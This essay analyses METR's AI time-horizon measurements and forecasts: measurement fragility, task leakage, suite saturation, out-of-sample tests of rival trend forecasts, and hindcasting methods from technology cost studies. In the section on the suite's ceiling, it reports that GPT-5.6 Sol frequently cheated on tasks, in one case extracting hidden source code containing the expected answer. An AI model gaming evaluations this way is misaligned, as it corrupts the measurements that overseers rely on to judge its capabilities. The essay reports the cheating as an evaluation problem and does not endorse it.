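The highest estimates are fragile, as one of METR's experiments shows. When METR edited Claude Opus 4.6's record so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures there make the whole curve shallower, and a shallower curve takes longer to fall to 50%. For most models, failures on long tasks limit this effect, but Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is so close to the length of the suite's longest tasks that it has too few of those failures.

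To estimate the effect of noise in the task lengths, METR added more noise, measured how much the horizons grew, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered the estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours and 38 minutes. METR warns against relying on the exact figure, since adding the same amount of noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

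Even a reduction of that size barely changes the slope. The increase from GPT-4's four minutes to 12 hours is seven and a half doublings in just under three years, or about one every four and a half months. With the lower figure for Claude Opus 4.6, the doubling time is about five months. Most of METR's alternatives would make recent progress somewhat slower, but growth would still be exponential under all of them.

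### Human times for the longest tasks

All of those checks largely take METR's tasks and the people who timed them as given. The original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range where the horizons of the best 2025 models fell. When METR enlarged the suite in January 2026, the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. But METR had measured human times for only five of those 31, and the other lengths are estimates.

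METR compared its estimates with human times on tasks that had both, and found that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. For a single person's measured time, the corresponding factor was about three. Tasks whose length METR overstated are overrepresented among those with the longest recorded lengths, so the errors don't average out there. This exaggerates the horizons of the models that pass those tasks.

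The slope also depends on which tasks METR includes. With the new suite, the doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth, from 165 days to 131, mainly because the estimates for GPT-4 went down and those for recent models went up. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, at 196 days, but METR reused the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

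Witkin argues most fully that errors in the human times could change the slope of the line, not just its height. METR recruited its testers mainly through its employees' professional contacts. For the 97 multi-step tasks in the original suite, it had 286 successful timings, about three per task. It paid people by the hour and gave a speed bonus only to the fastest, so an average participant could earn more by working slowly. Many also worked outside their speciality. Witkin argues that specialists would save little time on very short tasks but much more on long ones, so better timings would narrow the range of task lengths and lengthen the doubling time.

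The size of this effect depends on where the compression occurs. If specialists were no faster on one-second tasks and ten times faster on ten-hour tasks, with the advantage growing smoothly on a log scale in between, the doubling time would rise from 207 days to about 265. The line would stay straight because the correction multiplies every log horizon by the same factor. Thomas Kwa makes a similar point in his January 2026 note for METR, arguing that the tasks span such a wide range that even errors correlated with length wouldn't affect the long-run doubling time much.

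The recent slope is more sensitive to how task length is measured. If specialists were no faster on four-minute tasks and ten times faster on 12-hour tasks, the progress from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6 would shrink from seven and a half doublings to a little over four. The doubling time would rise from four and a half months to more than eight, and the acceleration since 2024 would disappear. Kwa reports that his colleague Tom Cunningham has raised this concern because most of the longer tasks have no human timings. The factor of ten is an assumption, but it is within the range by which METR's staff outpaced contractors on code the staff maintained.

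Some of the known errors make tasks look too short, the opposite of the direction Witkin describes. METR ignores people's failed attempts when it calculates task lengths. If it counted a failure after five hours as evidence that the task takes longer than five hours, its estimates would be longer. METR says that using an ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would also lengthen them, by about 25%.

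Witkin also suspects that some models have seen the answers. From METR's task descriptions, Witkin calculates that about a third of the multi-step tasks have public solutions and that almost two-thirds may have leaked into training data. METR reports a lower share for its larger suite, where 34 of 228 tasks have public statements and solutions. Excluding those 34 tasks changes the results little for most models, which is evidence against leaked answers as a general explanation of the trend.

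Claude Opus 4.6 is the exception, with its horizon dropping to seven hours and 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop comes from a few machine-learning research problems on which it did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorised answers. METR suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can move a horizon. Developers could also raise their models' scores without seeing the tasks, by training heavily on the same kinds of work. Many of the tasks between one and four hours long involve cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering, which AI companies have other reasons to train for.

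The tasks' limited realism is a separate weakness. Kwa and colleagues rated each task of a minute or more for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as changing surroundings or mistakes that can't be undone. Witkin points out that no model in the original study passed more than 30% of the messier half, and thinks this should have been the main result. That result would have made AI look less capable, but a low success rate at one time doesn't show how fast the rate is rising.

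### The ceiling of the task suite

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models passed almost everything in it. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

A few weeks later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond that limit. It cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the model's time horizon three times, using a different rule each time to count the attempts in which METR detected cheating.

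| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than four and a half doublings. At four months per doubling, how METR treats cheating makes as much difference as a year and a half of progress. GPT-5.6 Sol had already passed the month-long horizon of 167 hours under one rule, but was almost four doublings short of it under METR's standard rule.

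METR considers none of the three values a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research, partly because of other test scores OpenAI had shared and partly because of "the long-term trend in AI capabilities". That is a reasonable way to assess a single model when the measurements are this poor, but because the assessment is based partly on the trend, it can't also be evidence that the trend has continued.

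Longer tasks are slow and expensive to make. Collecting the human times for METR's earlier suites took several researcher-years. Tasks longer than 16 hours are also rarely self-contained, since people usually do such work together. Newer suites can go out of date quickly. METR worked with Epoch AI on MirrorCode, a set of tasks in which models rebuild existing software. Models had apparently partly saturated it before it was finished.

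By September 2026, METR was also using other tests. To assess Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks, including a test of conceptual reasoning and a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

In November, METR extended its time-horizon chart, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review. The new version includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended work. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. For example, they were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

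The extension is some evidence that the trend continued past the point where the old suite ended. The longest horizons are still difficult to measure, and the title of the update by Kinniment and colleagues describes AI capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

### Other kinds of work

The height of the line depends heavily on the kind of task. When METR applied the same method outside software, it found similar horizons for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter ones for operating a computer through its visual interface, partly because models perceive the screen poorly. In a note for METR, Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon is about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, compared with about two hours on METR's original software suite.

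A factor of 40 to 100 is between five and seven doublings, so if visual computer use improved at the long-run software rate, it would reach any given horizon three to four years after software did. METR reports similar exponential trends in the other domains it studied, which suggests the pattern is not peculiar to its task suite. But small differences in doubling time add up. Over 16 years, a domain that doubled every ten months instead of every seven would fall another eight doublings behind software.

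Naam sees a widening gap between the chart and research work inside AI companies, based partly on OpenAI's figures for 80% success between June and October 2026. Four months is a short period for estimating a growth rate, and the data come from whatever work the staff chose to give the models rather than from a fixed set of tasks.

In some domains, the method breaks down because human time is a poor predictor of AI success. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's attempt to apply it to questions about videos, where the correlation between human time and AI success was low. They also cite Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, who found human time a weak predictor across tasks from the wider labour market. OpenAI found that the price of a job in SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, did not correlate with the models' success rate, even though price should reflect the hours a job takes an engineer.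 Kwa writes that he still doesn't know why.

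## How the forecasts fared against models released later

METR first published its forecast in March 2025 and has since measured the horizons of newer models. These measurements allow an out-of-sample test, which compares a forecast with data that nobody used to make it. Such a test is stronger evidence than a good fit to past models, because a forecaster can always find a curve that fits those.

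### Measured horizons since Claude 3.7 Sonnet

The table gives METR's estimates in hours. The last column shows the prediction from doubling Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon every 207 days.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% interval | March 2026 correction | Prediction at 207 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.8 | Before | Starting point |
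| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 2.0 | 1.2 to 3.4 | Before | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 1.7 | 1.0 to 2.8 | Before | 1.3 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 3.6 | 2.0 to 8.0 | Before | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 5.3 | 2.8 to 12.2 | Before | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | About 12 | 5.3 to 66 | After | 3.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 | Beyond the reliable range | After | 3.8 |

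The first five estimates come from METR's January 2026 update, which predates the correction that lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The rise from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 may therefore be slightly larger than shown here.

METR warns that its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models, and lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent releases without a time-horizon estimate. It chooses which models to evaluate partly for their relevance to risk and partly out of curiosity, and each evaluation takes at least a week or two.

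### The first year

Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 60 minutes. Doubling every 207 days, the horizon would have doubled 1.67 times in that period and reached 3.2 hours. Doubling every 89 days, the rate METR fitted to models released since 2024, it would have doubled 3.89 times and reached 14.8 hours. The measured horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours.

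The forecast from the long-run slope was too low by almost two doublings, while the forecast from the recent slope was too high by less than a third of a doubling. Even the lower end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, is well above the long-run forecast of 3.2 hours.

Measurement error probably doesn't explain the departure from the long-run slope. It could if Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon was at the top of its interval, 106 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6's was at the bottom of its own, which would make the doubling time over the year 218 days. But errors in the tasks mostly affect both models alike, so they are unlikely to push the two estimates this far apart.

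Task length kept growing exponentially from early 2025 through Claude Opus 4.6, but faster than a forecast of one doubling every seven months would have predicted. An exponential drawn from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6 doubles every 97 days and passes within half a doubling of all four models between them. Linear growth between the same two endpoints would miss Claude Opus 4 by more than a doubling, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by almost one.

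The test covers only 3.6 doublings, or about four if it includes Claude Mythos Preview. A month of work is 7.4 doublings from one hour, so the test covers about half of that range. Over so few doublings, a slight upward curve would look much like a straight line.

Growth has been faster than the original forecast assumed, which brings forward the projected date for a month-long horizon. The horizon was 12 hours in February 2026, 3.8 doublings short of a month. Even if the doubling time had immediately returned to the old 207 days, the horizon would reach a month in about April 2028, more than a year before METR's central date of mid-2029. At 89 days per doubling, it would get there in January 2027.

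### METR's verdict on its own forecast

In January 2026, METR described the rate of increase in its 2025 measurements as "consistent with historical trends". That was a fair reading of the results on its original suite of 170 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes on that suite, and doubling it every 207 days predicts 97 minutes for GPT-5, 137 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 140 for Claude Opus 4.5. METR measured 138, 173 and 289 minutes. All three measurements were above the predictions, though the intervals for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were wide enough to include the predicted values.

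The forecast did worse on the enlarged suite, which the same announcement introduced. The prediction becomes 104 minutes for GPT-5, below an interval that starts at 117, and 150 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, below an interval that starts at 170. The forecasting rule and the two models were the same, but METR had changed the tasks and the software used to run them. The new software seems to have mattered little, since Claude Opus 4.5 got 270 minutes with it on the old tasks, compared with 289 with the old software.

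The doubling time for the whole series since 2019 was still 196 days after a year of new models, but this is only weak support for the extrapolation. The fitted line starts seven years back with GPT-2, at a task length of two seconds, so a year of faster growth at the other end steepens it only slightly. METR does mention that the points fit the line a little less well with the new estimates, as one would expect if the slope had changed near the end.

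METR's forecast was right about exponential growth, but its slope was too cautious.

### Did the slope change in 2024?

METR's fitted doubling times, in days, depend heavily on where the fit begins.

| Models included | Original suite | Enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162 to 223) | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129 to 211) | 131 (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The three rows overlap, because the models since 2024 also appear in the other two, so they are not independent findings. They also don't show when the change happened. In August 2025, Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 for 2025, which looks more like a gradual acceleration than a break at the start of 2024.

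Choosing the start date after seeing the data can exaggerate a break. Suppose an analyst tries ten possible dates on a trend that never changed, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the ten tests were independent, there would be a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Real tests overlap, so the chance is lower, but still above 5%.

o3's position above the long-run line had a p-value of 0.006. That figure holds if o3 was tested simply because it was the newest model, but if it was picked as the most extreme of 12 models, the chance of finding one that extreme is about 7%.

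Other benchmarks offer some support for the date. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of capability clearly sped up at about the time the first reasoning models (trained to work through a problem before answering) appeared in 2024. It warns that the speed-up may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for AI, which could explain part of the apparent acceleration in 2024. Leading models crossed this range between GPT-4, at about four minutes, and o1, which Lee puts at 40 minutes in December 2024. But the finding doesn't explain the growth from one hour to 12, which was entirely above that range.

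According to ErnestScribbler, the doubling time could be wrong if more skilled people set the times for the harder tasks. Nobody outside METR can test for this bias because METR has not released the necessary data.

METR published the 89-day doubling time on 29 January 2026, a week before Claude Opus 4.6 came out, so that model is a cleaner test of it. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours, the 89-day doubling time predicts 9.4 hours for Opus 4.6, while the 207-day doubling time predicts 6.8. Both predictions fall within Opus 4.6's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so this test can't show which is more accurate. The evidence for faster growth comes from the full year since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and METR used most of that year's models to estimate the 89-day figure. The evidence that growth sped up is much stronger than the evidence for any particular new doubling time.

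### How the rival forecasts did

The next table applies several rules to Claude Opus 4.6. The exponential rules all start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes.

| Rule | Published | Prediction in hours | Error in doublings | Inside the interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days per doubling | 2025 | 3.2 | 1.9 too low | No |
| Greenblatt's 135 days | August 2025 | 5.9 | 1.0 too low | Yes |
| METR's 131 days, since 2023 | January 2026 | 6.3 | 0.9 too low | Yes |
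| METR's 89 days, since 2024 | January 2026 | 14.8 | 0.3 too high | Yes |
| Sigmoid with its inflection in June 2025 | February 2026 | 3.2 | 1.9 too low | No |

The sigmoid approximates the curve that Ge and colleagues fitted, and levels off at about three and a half hours. Their preprint, dated 9 February 2026, leaves out Claude Opus 4.5, which METR had added to its chart seven weeks earlier. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 was 4.8 hours, which is above the sigmoid's ceiling, although the interval around the estimate extended below it. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February, and the whole interval for that model was above the ceiling.

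The sigmoid and METR's long-run exponential made the same prediction for this model, so they missed by the same amount. The sigmoid followed the steep rise of 2025 and then flattened, while the exponential rose slowly throughout, and the two curves happened to meet in early February. The result is therefore evidence against an imminent plateau, but it doesn't support the seven-month doubling time or rule out a sigmoid with a much higher ceiling.

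Ge and colleagues said they were showing how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not offering a rigorous forecast of their own. Their two-technology model puts the inflection in reasoning at 6 June 2026. By then, METR's suite could no longer measure the best models well enough to test that prediction.

Forecasts of very fast growth were also wrong. Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments for a horizon of eight hours by August 2025, which would have required a doubling about every two months. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours on the original suite.

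The *AI 2027* scenario fared similarly at first. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that the scenario's superexponential line put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, whereas GPT-5's was 25 minutes. METR's 50% horizons are usually four to six times its 80% horizons, which would give Claude Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon of roughly an hour, two doublings short of the line. By the same ratio, an 80% horizon of four hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of 16 to 24 hours. Claude Mythos Preview may have been at about that level a few months later, so the line was early, but perhaps not by very long.

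Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, revised a forecast within weeks in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. On 14 January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the best model's time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The median implied a doubling time of just under six months, a compromise weighted towards the long-run trend. Claude Opus 4.6 then solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. By 5 March, Cotra expected a horizon of more than 100 hours by December.

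It may be impossible to tell whether the revised forecast came true. Cotra doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to check it, or that the measure would stay meaningful. A team can split a month-long project into parts, though several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging. If AI agents could divide projects as well as people do, a system that reliably handled 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size. Cotra thought this probably wouldn't fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself take two months.

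### Evidence from the rest of 2026

The 207-day slope predicted a horizon of about five hours by mid-June 2026, and the 89-day slope predicted about 41 hours. These predictions fall almost exactly at the two ends of METR's standard interval for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from around that time, so its result doesn't show which slope forecast better.

According to internal records in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate of its agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The odds of success grew about 2.9-fold on the shorter tasks and 3.6-fold on the longer ones. If doubling the time horizon multiplies the odds by 1.8, as it roughly does on METR's tasks, these gains amount to about two doublings in seven months, or one every three to four months.

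That conversion is crude, and success rates vary widely with the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve its models.

The widening gap that Naam sees at 80% success also comes partly from OpenAI's data, and both readings can be right. In March, the odds of success were twice as high on the shorter tasks as on the longer ones, but by October they were only 1.6 times as high. This shallower decline with task length widens the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons, so agents can make rapid progress on long tasks without becoming dependable on short ones. METR has found similar trends at both success rates on its own tasks, but these may not hold for this kind of work.

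There are also signs of a second acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential evidence from inside the company. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to three times. The comparison uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. If the log of the horizon rises linearly with that index, doubling the rate would halve the horizon's doubling time.

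The evidence for this depends partly on models the public has never used. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* concedes that, with public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in the rate. The result surprised forecasters, including METR's own team, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Outsiders can't easily check the result because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

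## Tests of trend extrapolation on historical data

Researchers can check METR's forecast against only about a year of reliable measurements made since it appeared, which amounts to one test of one trend. Cost records for other technologies go back decades, so researchers can test extrapolation on them thousands of times. In a hindcast, they give a forecasting method only the early part of a historical series and score its predictions against the rest. Unlike a list of famous predictions, a systematic hindcast has a stated rule for choosing the series and counts every miss.

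### Costs as a random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to polystyrene and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They forecast each technology's later costs from every possible past year, using only the latest six years of data available at that point, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This gave 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead. The forecasts overlap heavily, so Farmer and Lafond judged statistical significance by running the same procedure on simulated datasets.

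Their basic model is a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the log of the cost in year t, μ is the drift (the average yearly change) and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. METR's regression assumes that AI models scatter around a fixed line, so one model far above the line gives no reason to expect the next to be above it too. In a random walk, shocks are permanent, so if a cost falls unusually far one year, the next year's change starts from the new, lower level. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk forecast more accurately on average than a regression on time, especially over short periods.

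The estimated drift is the total change in cost over the last m years divided by m, so it depends only on the first and last costs in the window. The forecast continues from the latest cost at that slope.

If τ is the number of years ahead, the expected squared error of the forecast is:

K² · (τ + τ²/m)

The first term, τ, comes from future shocks. Each year adds an independent shock with variance K², so τ years add τ · K². The second term comes from error in the estimated slope. The slope is an average of m noisy changes, so its variance is K²/m. Extending it for τ years multiplies the error by τ and the variance by τ². The two terms are equal when τ = m, meaning the forecast covers as many years as the past data used to estimate the slope. For longer forecasts, the slope term is larger.

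Farmer and Lafond mostly estimated each trend from five yearly changes. The typical forecast error is then 1.1 times K one year ahead, 3.2 times K five years ahead, and 10 times K 20 years ahead. A forecaster also has to estimate K from the same changes. With m changes, that multiplies the expected squared error, in units of the estimated K², by (m − 1)/(m − 3), and gives the errors a Student's t distribution, a bell curve with fatter tails.

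K is the only term in the formula that depends on the technology. So when Farmer and Lafond divided each error by K and by the square root of the bracket, the errors of every technology at every distance should have followed the same curve. They nearly did, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicts. This seems to be mainly because a shock in one year tends to carry over into the next. With 63% of each shock carrying over, the model's predictions matched the errors across all 20 years. But Farmer and Lafond chose 63% to fit the errors, and the estimate from individual technologies' records was about 25%, so part of the excess may have another cause.

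The resulting ranges are wide even for solar panels, whose price had fallen fairly steadily, by about 10% a year over 33 years, with a K of 0.15. Farmer and Lafond still gave the price a 5% chance of being higher in 2030 than in 2013. The expected fall in the log price over those 17 years is 1.7, and the standard error is just over 1.0 with the carry-over included.

Farmer and Lafond did not remove trends that broke, so the errors include those from broken trends. Errors shrank as the window of data used to fit the trends lengthened to 16 years, which suggests that the slopes were fairly stable. Progress was somewhat slower than forecast over long horizons, but the difference could have been chance for forecasts up to 11 years ahead.

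The choice of technologies makes the results look better than a real forecaster's would have been. Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies whose complete records showed improvement. They dropped 13, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster partway through one of those series could not have known that it would later be dropped. If a cost fell for ten years and then climbed back, the count leaves out the forecasts that failed. Farmer and Lafond got similar results after removing half of the 53 remaining technologies at random, but that check can't detect this problem because all 53 had been selected in the same way.

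### Error bars for task length

Farmer and Lafond's formula can also put error bars on METR's horizons. The calculation below is a rough illustration and is not from either group's paper.

With yearly steps, the series runs from GPT-2 (two seconds, February 2019) to Claude Opus 4.6 (12 hours, February 2026). That is 14.4 doublings in seven years, so m is 7 and the drift is 2.06 doublings a year. Three more years at that pace add 6.2 doublings, which gives a horizon of about 865 hours, or five months of work, in February 2029.

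K is harder to estimate because METR has few models from the early years. The horizon grew by 6.9 doublings in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, by 3.9 in the two years to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by 3.6 in the year to Claude Opus 4.6. Adjusted for the different lengths of these periods, K is about 1.3 doublings, which means that the horizon typically ends a year above or below the trend by a factor of about two and a half. K is 1.2 for DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving of the 53 technologies.

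The error three years ahead is then:

τ + τ²/m = 3 + 9/7 = 4.29

standard error = 1.3 · √4.29 = 2.7 doublings

An 80% range extends 1.28 standard errors in each direction, which here is 3.4 doublings, or a factor of 11. The range for February 2029 is therefore 79 hours to about 9,400 hours, or two weeks to nearly five years of work. On the same assumptions, the horizon has about an 80% chance of having passed one month of work by then.

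The range depends considerably on K. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster have larger shocks, and fitted two curves to this relationship. At task length's rate of improvement, one curve gives a K of 0.9 doublings and the other gives 1.6.

| Assumption about the shocks | 80% range for February 2029, in hours |
|---|---|
| K of 0.9, from one of the fitted curves | 150 to 4,900 |
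| K of 1.3, from METR's horizons | 79 to 9,400 |
| K of 1.3, with 63% carry-over between years | 44 to 17,000 |
| K of 1.6, from the other fitted curve | 46 to 16,000 |

Both curves have to be extended beyond the data to apply to AI task length. The cost of DNA sequencing halved about every ten months, whereas AI task length has doubled about every six.

All four ranges are much wider than the gap between forecasts that use the disputed slopes. Estimating the drift from the last three years alone would raise the central forecast from 865 hours to about 2,200, or by 1.3 doublings, while the 80% range extends at least 2.5 doublings above and below the central forecast.

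The same method would also have widened the error bars on METR's original forecast. In early 2025, a forecaster could have started from a one-hour horizon, assumed a doubling every 207 days and taken K from the lower of the two fitted curves, which gives 0.84 doublings at that pace. The 80% range for when AI would reach a month-long horizon would have run from January 2028 to August 2031. That is about three and a half years, while Kwa and colleagues gave a two-year range. Much of the difference comes from allowing for future shocks.

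The following year's result was unusual even with these wider error bars. Claude Opus 4.6's task length was 1.9 doublings above the 207-day forecast, or slightly more than two standard errors. A miss that large in either direction should happen about 3% of the time. Either the slope changed or task length is noisier than its rate of improvement would suggest, and one year of data isn't enough to tell which.

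The formula also treats the latest horizon as exactly known, although METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is very uncertain. An error in the starting point shifts the whole forecast. But part of the apparently large K may be measurement error, which does not build up from year to year as real shocks do. The ranges in the table could therefore be too wide or too narrow.

### Wright's law and Moore's law

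Many people would trust an extrapolation more if it were based on a cause rather than just the passage of time. Wright's law, often explained as learning by doing, does this for technology costs. The aircraft engineer Theodore Wright suggested in 1936 that a product's cost falls by a constant percentage each time its cumulative production doubles. Under the rival rule, a generalised Moore's law, costs fall by a constant percentage each year, regardless of how much is produced.

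In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six such laws on 62 technologies with between 10 and 39 years of data. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was only slightly behind. A rule based on annual production alone did worse on short-range forecasts. A rule by the economist William Nordhaus, which combined time and cumulative production, fitted past data well but made large and erratic errors on new data, so Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. Differences in forecast accuracy between technologies were about ten times as large as those between laws.

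The two laws perform alike because production has usually grown exponentially too. With cost c, cumulative production x and time t, the two trends are:

c = a · e^(−μt)

x = b · e^(rt)

Here a and b are the starting values, μ is the rate at which the cost falls and r is the rate at which cumulative production grows. Solving the second equation for t and substituting it into the first gives:

c = a · (x/b)^(−μ/r)

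If a technology's cost falls exponentially at rate μ while its cumulative production grows exponentially at rate r, then cost falls as a power of cumulative production, with exponent μ/r. This is Wright's law, although the derivation doesn't assume that production causes costs to fall. Devendra Sahal pointed out the equivalence in 1979. Nagy and colleagues confirmed that the exponent they measured for each technology was close to μ/r.

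In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) repeated the comparison on 51 technologies, using Farmer and Lafond's random-walk method. They supplied Wright's law with actual future production figures, which a real forecaster would have to guess, but it still did only slightly better than Moore's law. When one law made a large error, the other usually did too.

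Cumulative production adds little information beyond the date because it grows so smoothly. It is the sum of all years so far, so one good or bad year barely affects it. A formula derived by Lafond and colleagues implies that if production grows by about 10% a year, the yearly growth of cumulative production fluctuates only about a fifth as much as that of production.

For solar panels, Lafond and colleagues estimate that μ is 0.121 and r is 0.318. Cumulative production then doubles every 2.2 years, and the price falls by 23% with each doubling. If both trends continue, the two laws give the same forecast. But if the growth rate of cumulative production fell by half, Moore's law would still predict a 70% price drop over ten years, while Wright's law would predict a 45% drop.

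The evidence on whether Moore's law or Wright's law is closer to the truth is mixed. Nagy and colleagues suspect that Moore's law would do worse over longer periods, because information technology has improved faster than exponentially over long spans. Lafond and colleagues cite research on fields where costs fell exponentially even though experience, measured by the number of patents each year, did not grow exponentially. Falling costs may also cause production to grow, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. The exponent in Wright's law may therefore have little to do with learning. For example, the cost measure for milk improved by 2% a year while cumulative production grew by less than 1% a year. Taken literally, Wright's law would then imply that doubling all the milk ever produced would cut the cost by more than 80%.

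These studies offer some support for extrapolating without a mechanism. When Lafond and colleagues added a plausible driver and its true future values, the forecasts hardly improved, but this was because the driver kept growing as before. METR's chart has the same ambiguity because it uses release dates in place of inputs that have also grown steadily. The hindcasts contain too few interruptions in growth to test what happens when a driver slows.

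### Forecasting competitions and damped trends

Forecasters of business and economic data have tested extrapolation on a much larger scale. Since 1982, Spyros Makridakis and others have run the M competitions, in which entrants forecast time series and the organisers compare the forecasts with values they held back. M3 had 3,003 series and M4 had 100,000. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, point out that M4's series were anonymous and covered different, unstated periods, so entrants could not use any knowledge of the subject. This makes M4 an unusually pure test of extrapolation without a mechanism.

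For decades, simple forecasting methods were competitive with more complex ones. *The M4 competition* (Makridakis and Petropoulos, 2020) traces this result to a 1979 study, in which repeating the last value, adjusted for the season, was slightly more accurate than the leading statistical method of the time. The first two M competitions had similar results, and a simple technique called the Theta method did best in M3.

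The winner of M4 was a hybrid of a neural network and exponential smoothing (which averages past values, with more weight on recent ones). Its errors were 9.4% lower than those of a benchmark that averaged three simple smoothing methods, and Makridakis and Petropoulos concluded that complex methods had finally overtaken simple ones. But complexity alone did not help. According to the University of Nicosia's *The M competitions and their far reaching contributions*, none of the six entries that used only machine learning beat the benchmark, and only one beat a forecast that repeated the seasonally adjusted last value. Complex methods in M4 also had 100,000 series to learn from, whereas METR's chart is a single short series.

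Successful simple methods often extend a trend at less than its full slope. The Theta method fits a straight line and then adds only half its slope to a smoothed estimate of the current level. A more gradual version is the damped trend:

forecast for h steps ahead = L + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) · b

L is the current level, b is the current slope and φ is a damping factor between 0 and 1. If φ equals 1, the bracket equals h and the forecast is a straight line. If φ is less than 1, each step adds less than the one before, and the bracket never exceeds φ/(1 − φ).

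If the level is METR's 12-hour horizon on a log scale and the slope is two doublings a year, the formula adds the number of doublings shown in the table.

| Damping factor | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (straight line) | 2.0 | 6.0 | 20.0 | None |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 11.7 | 18 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 7.1 | 8 |

A month-long horizon is 3.8 doublings away. The straight line reaches it in 1.9 years and the two damped trends in 2.3 and 2.9 years, so damping delays that date by a year at most. After ten years, though, the horizon on the straight line is more than eight doublings above the higher of the damped trends, or over 300 times as long.

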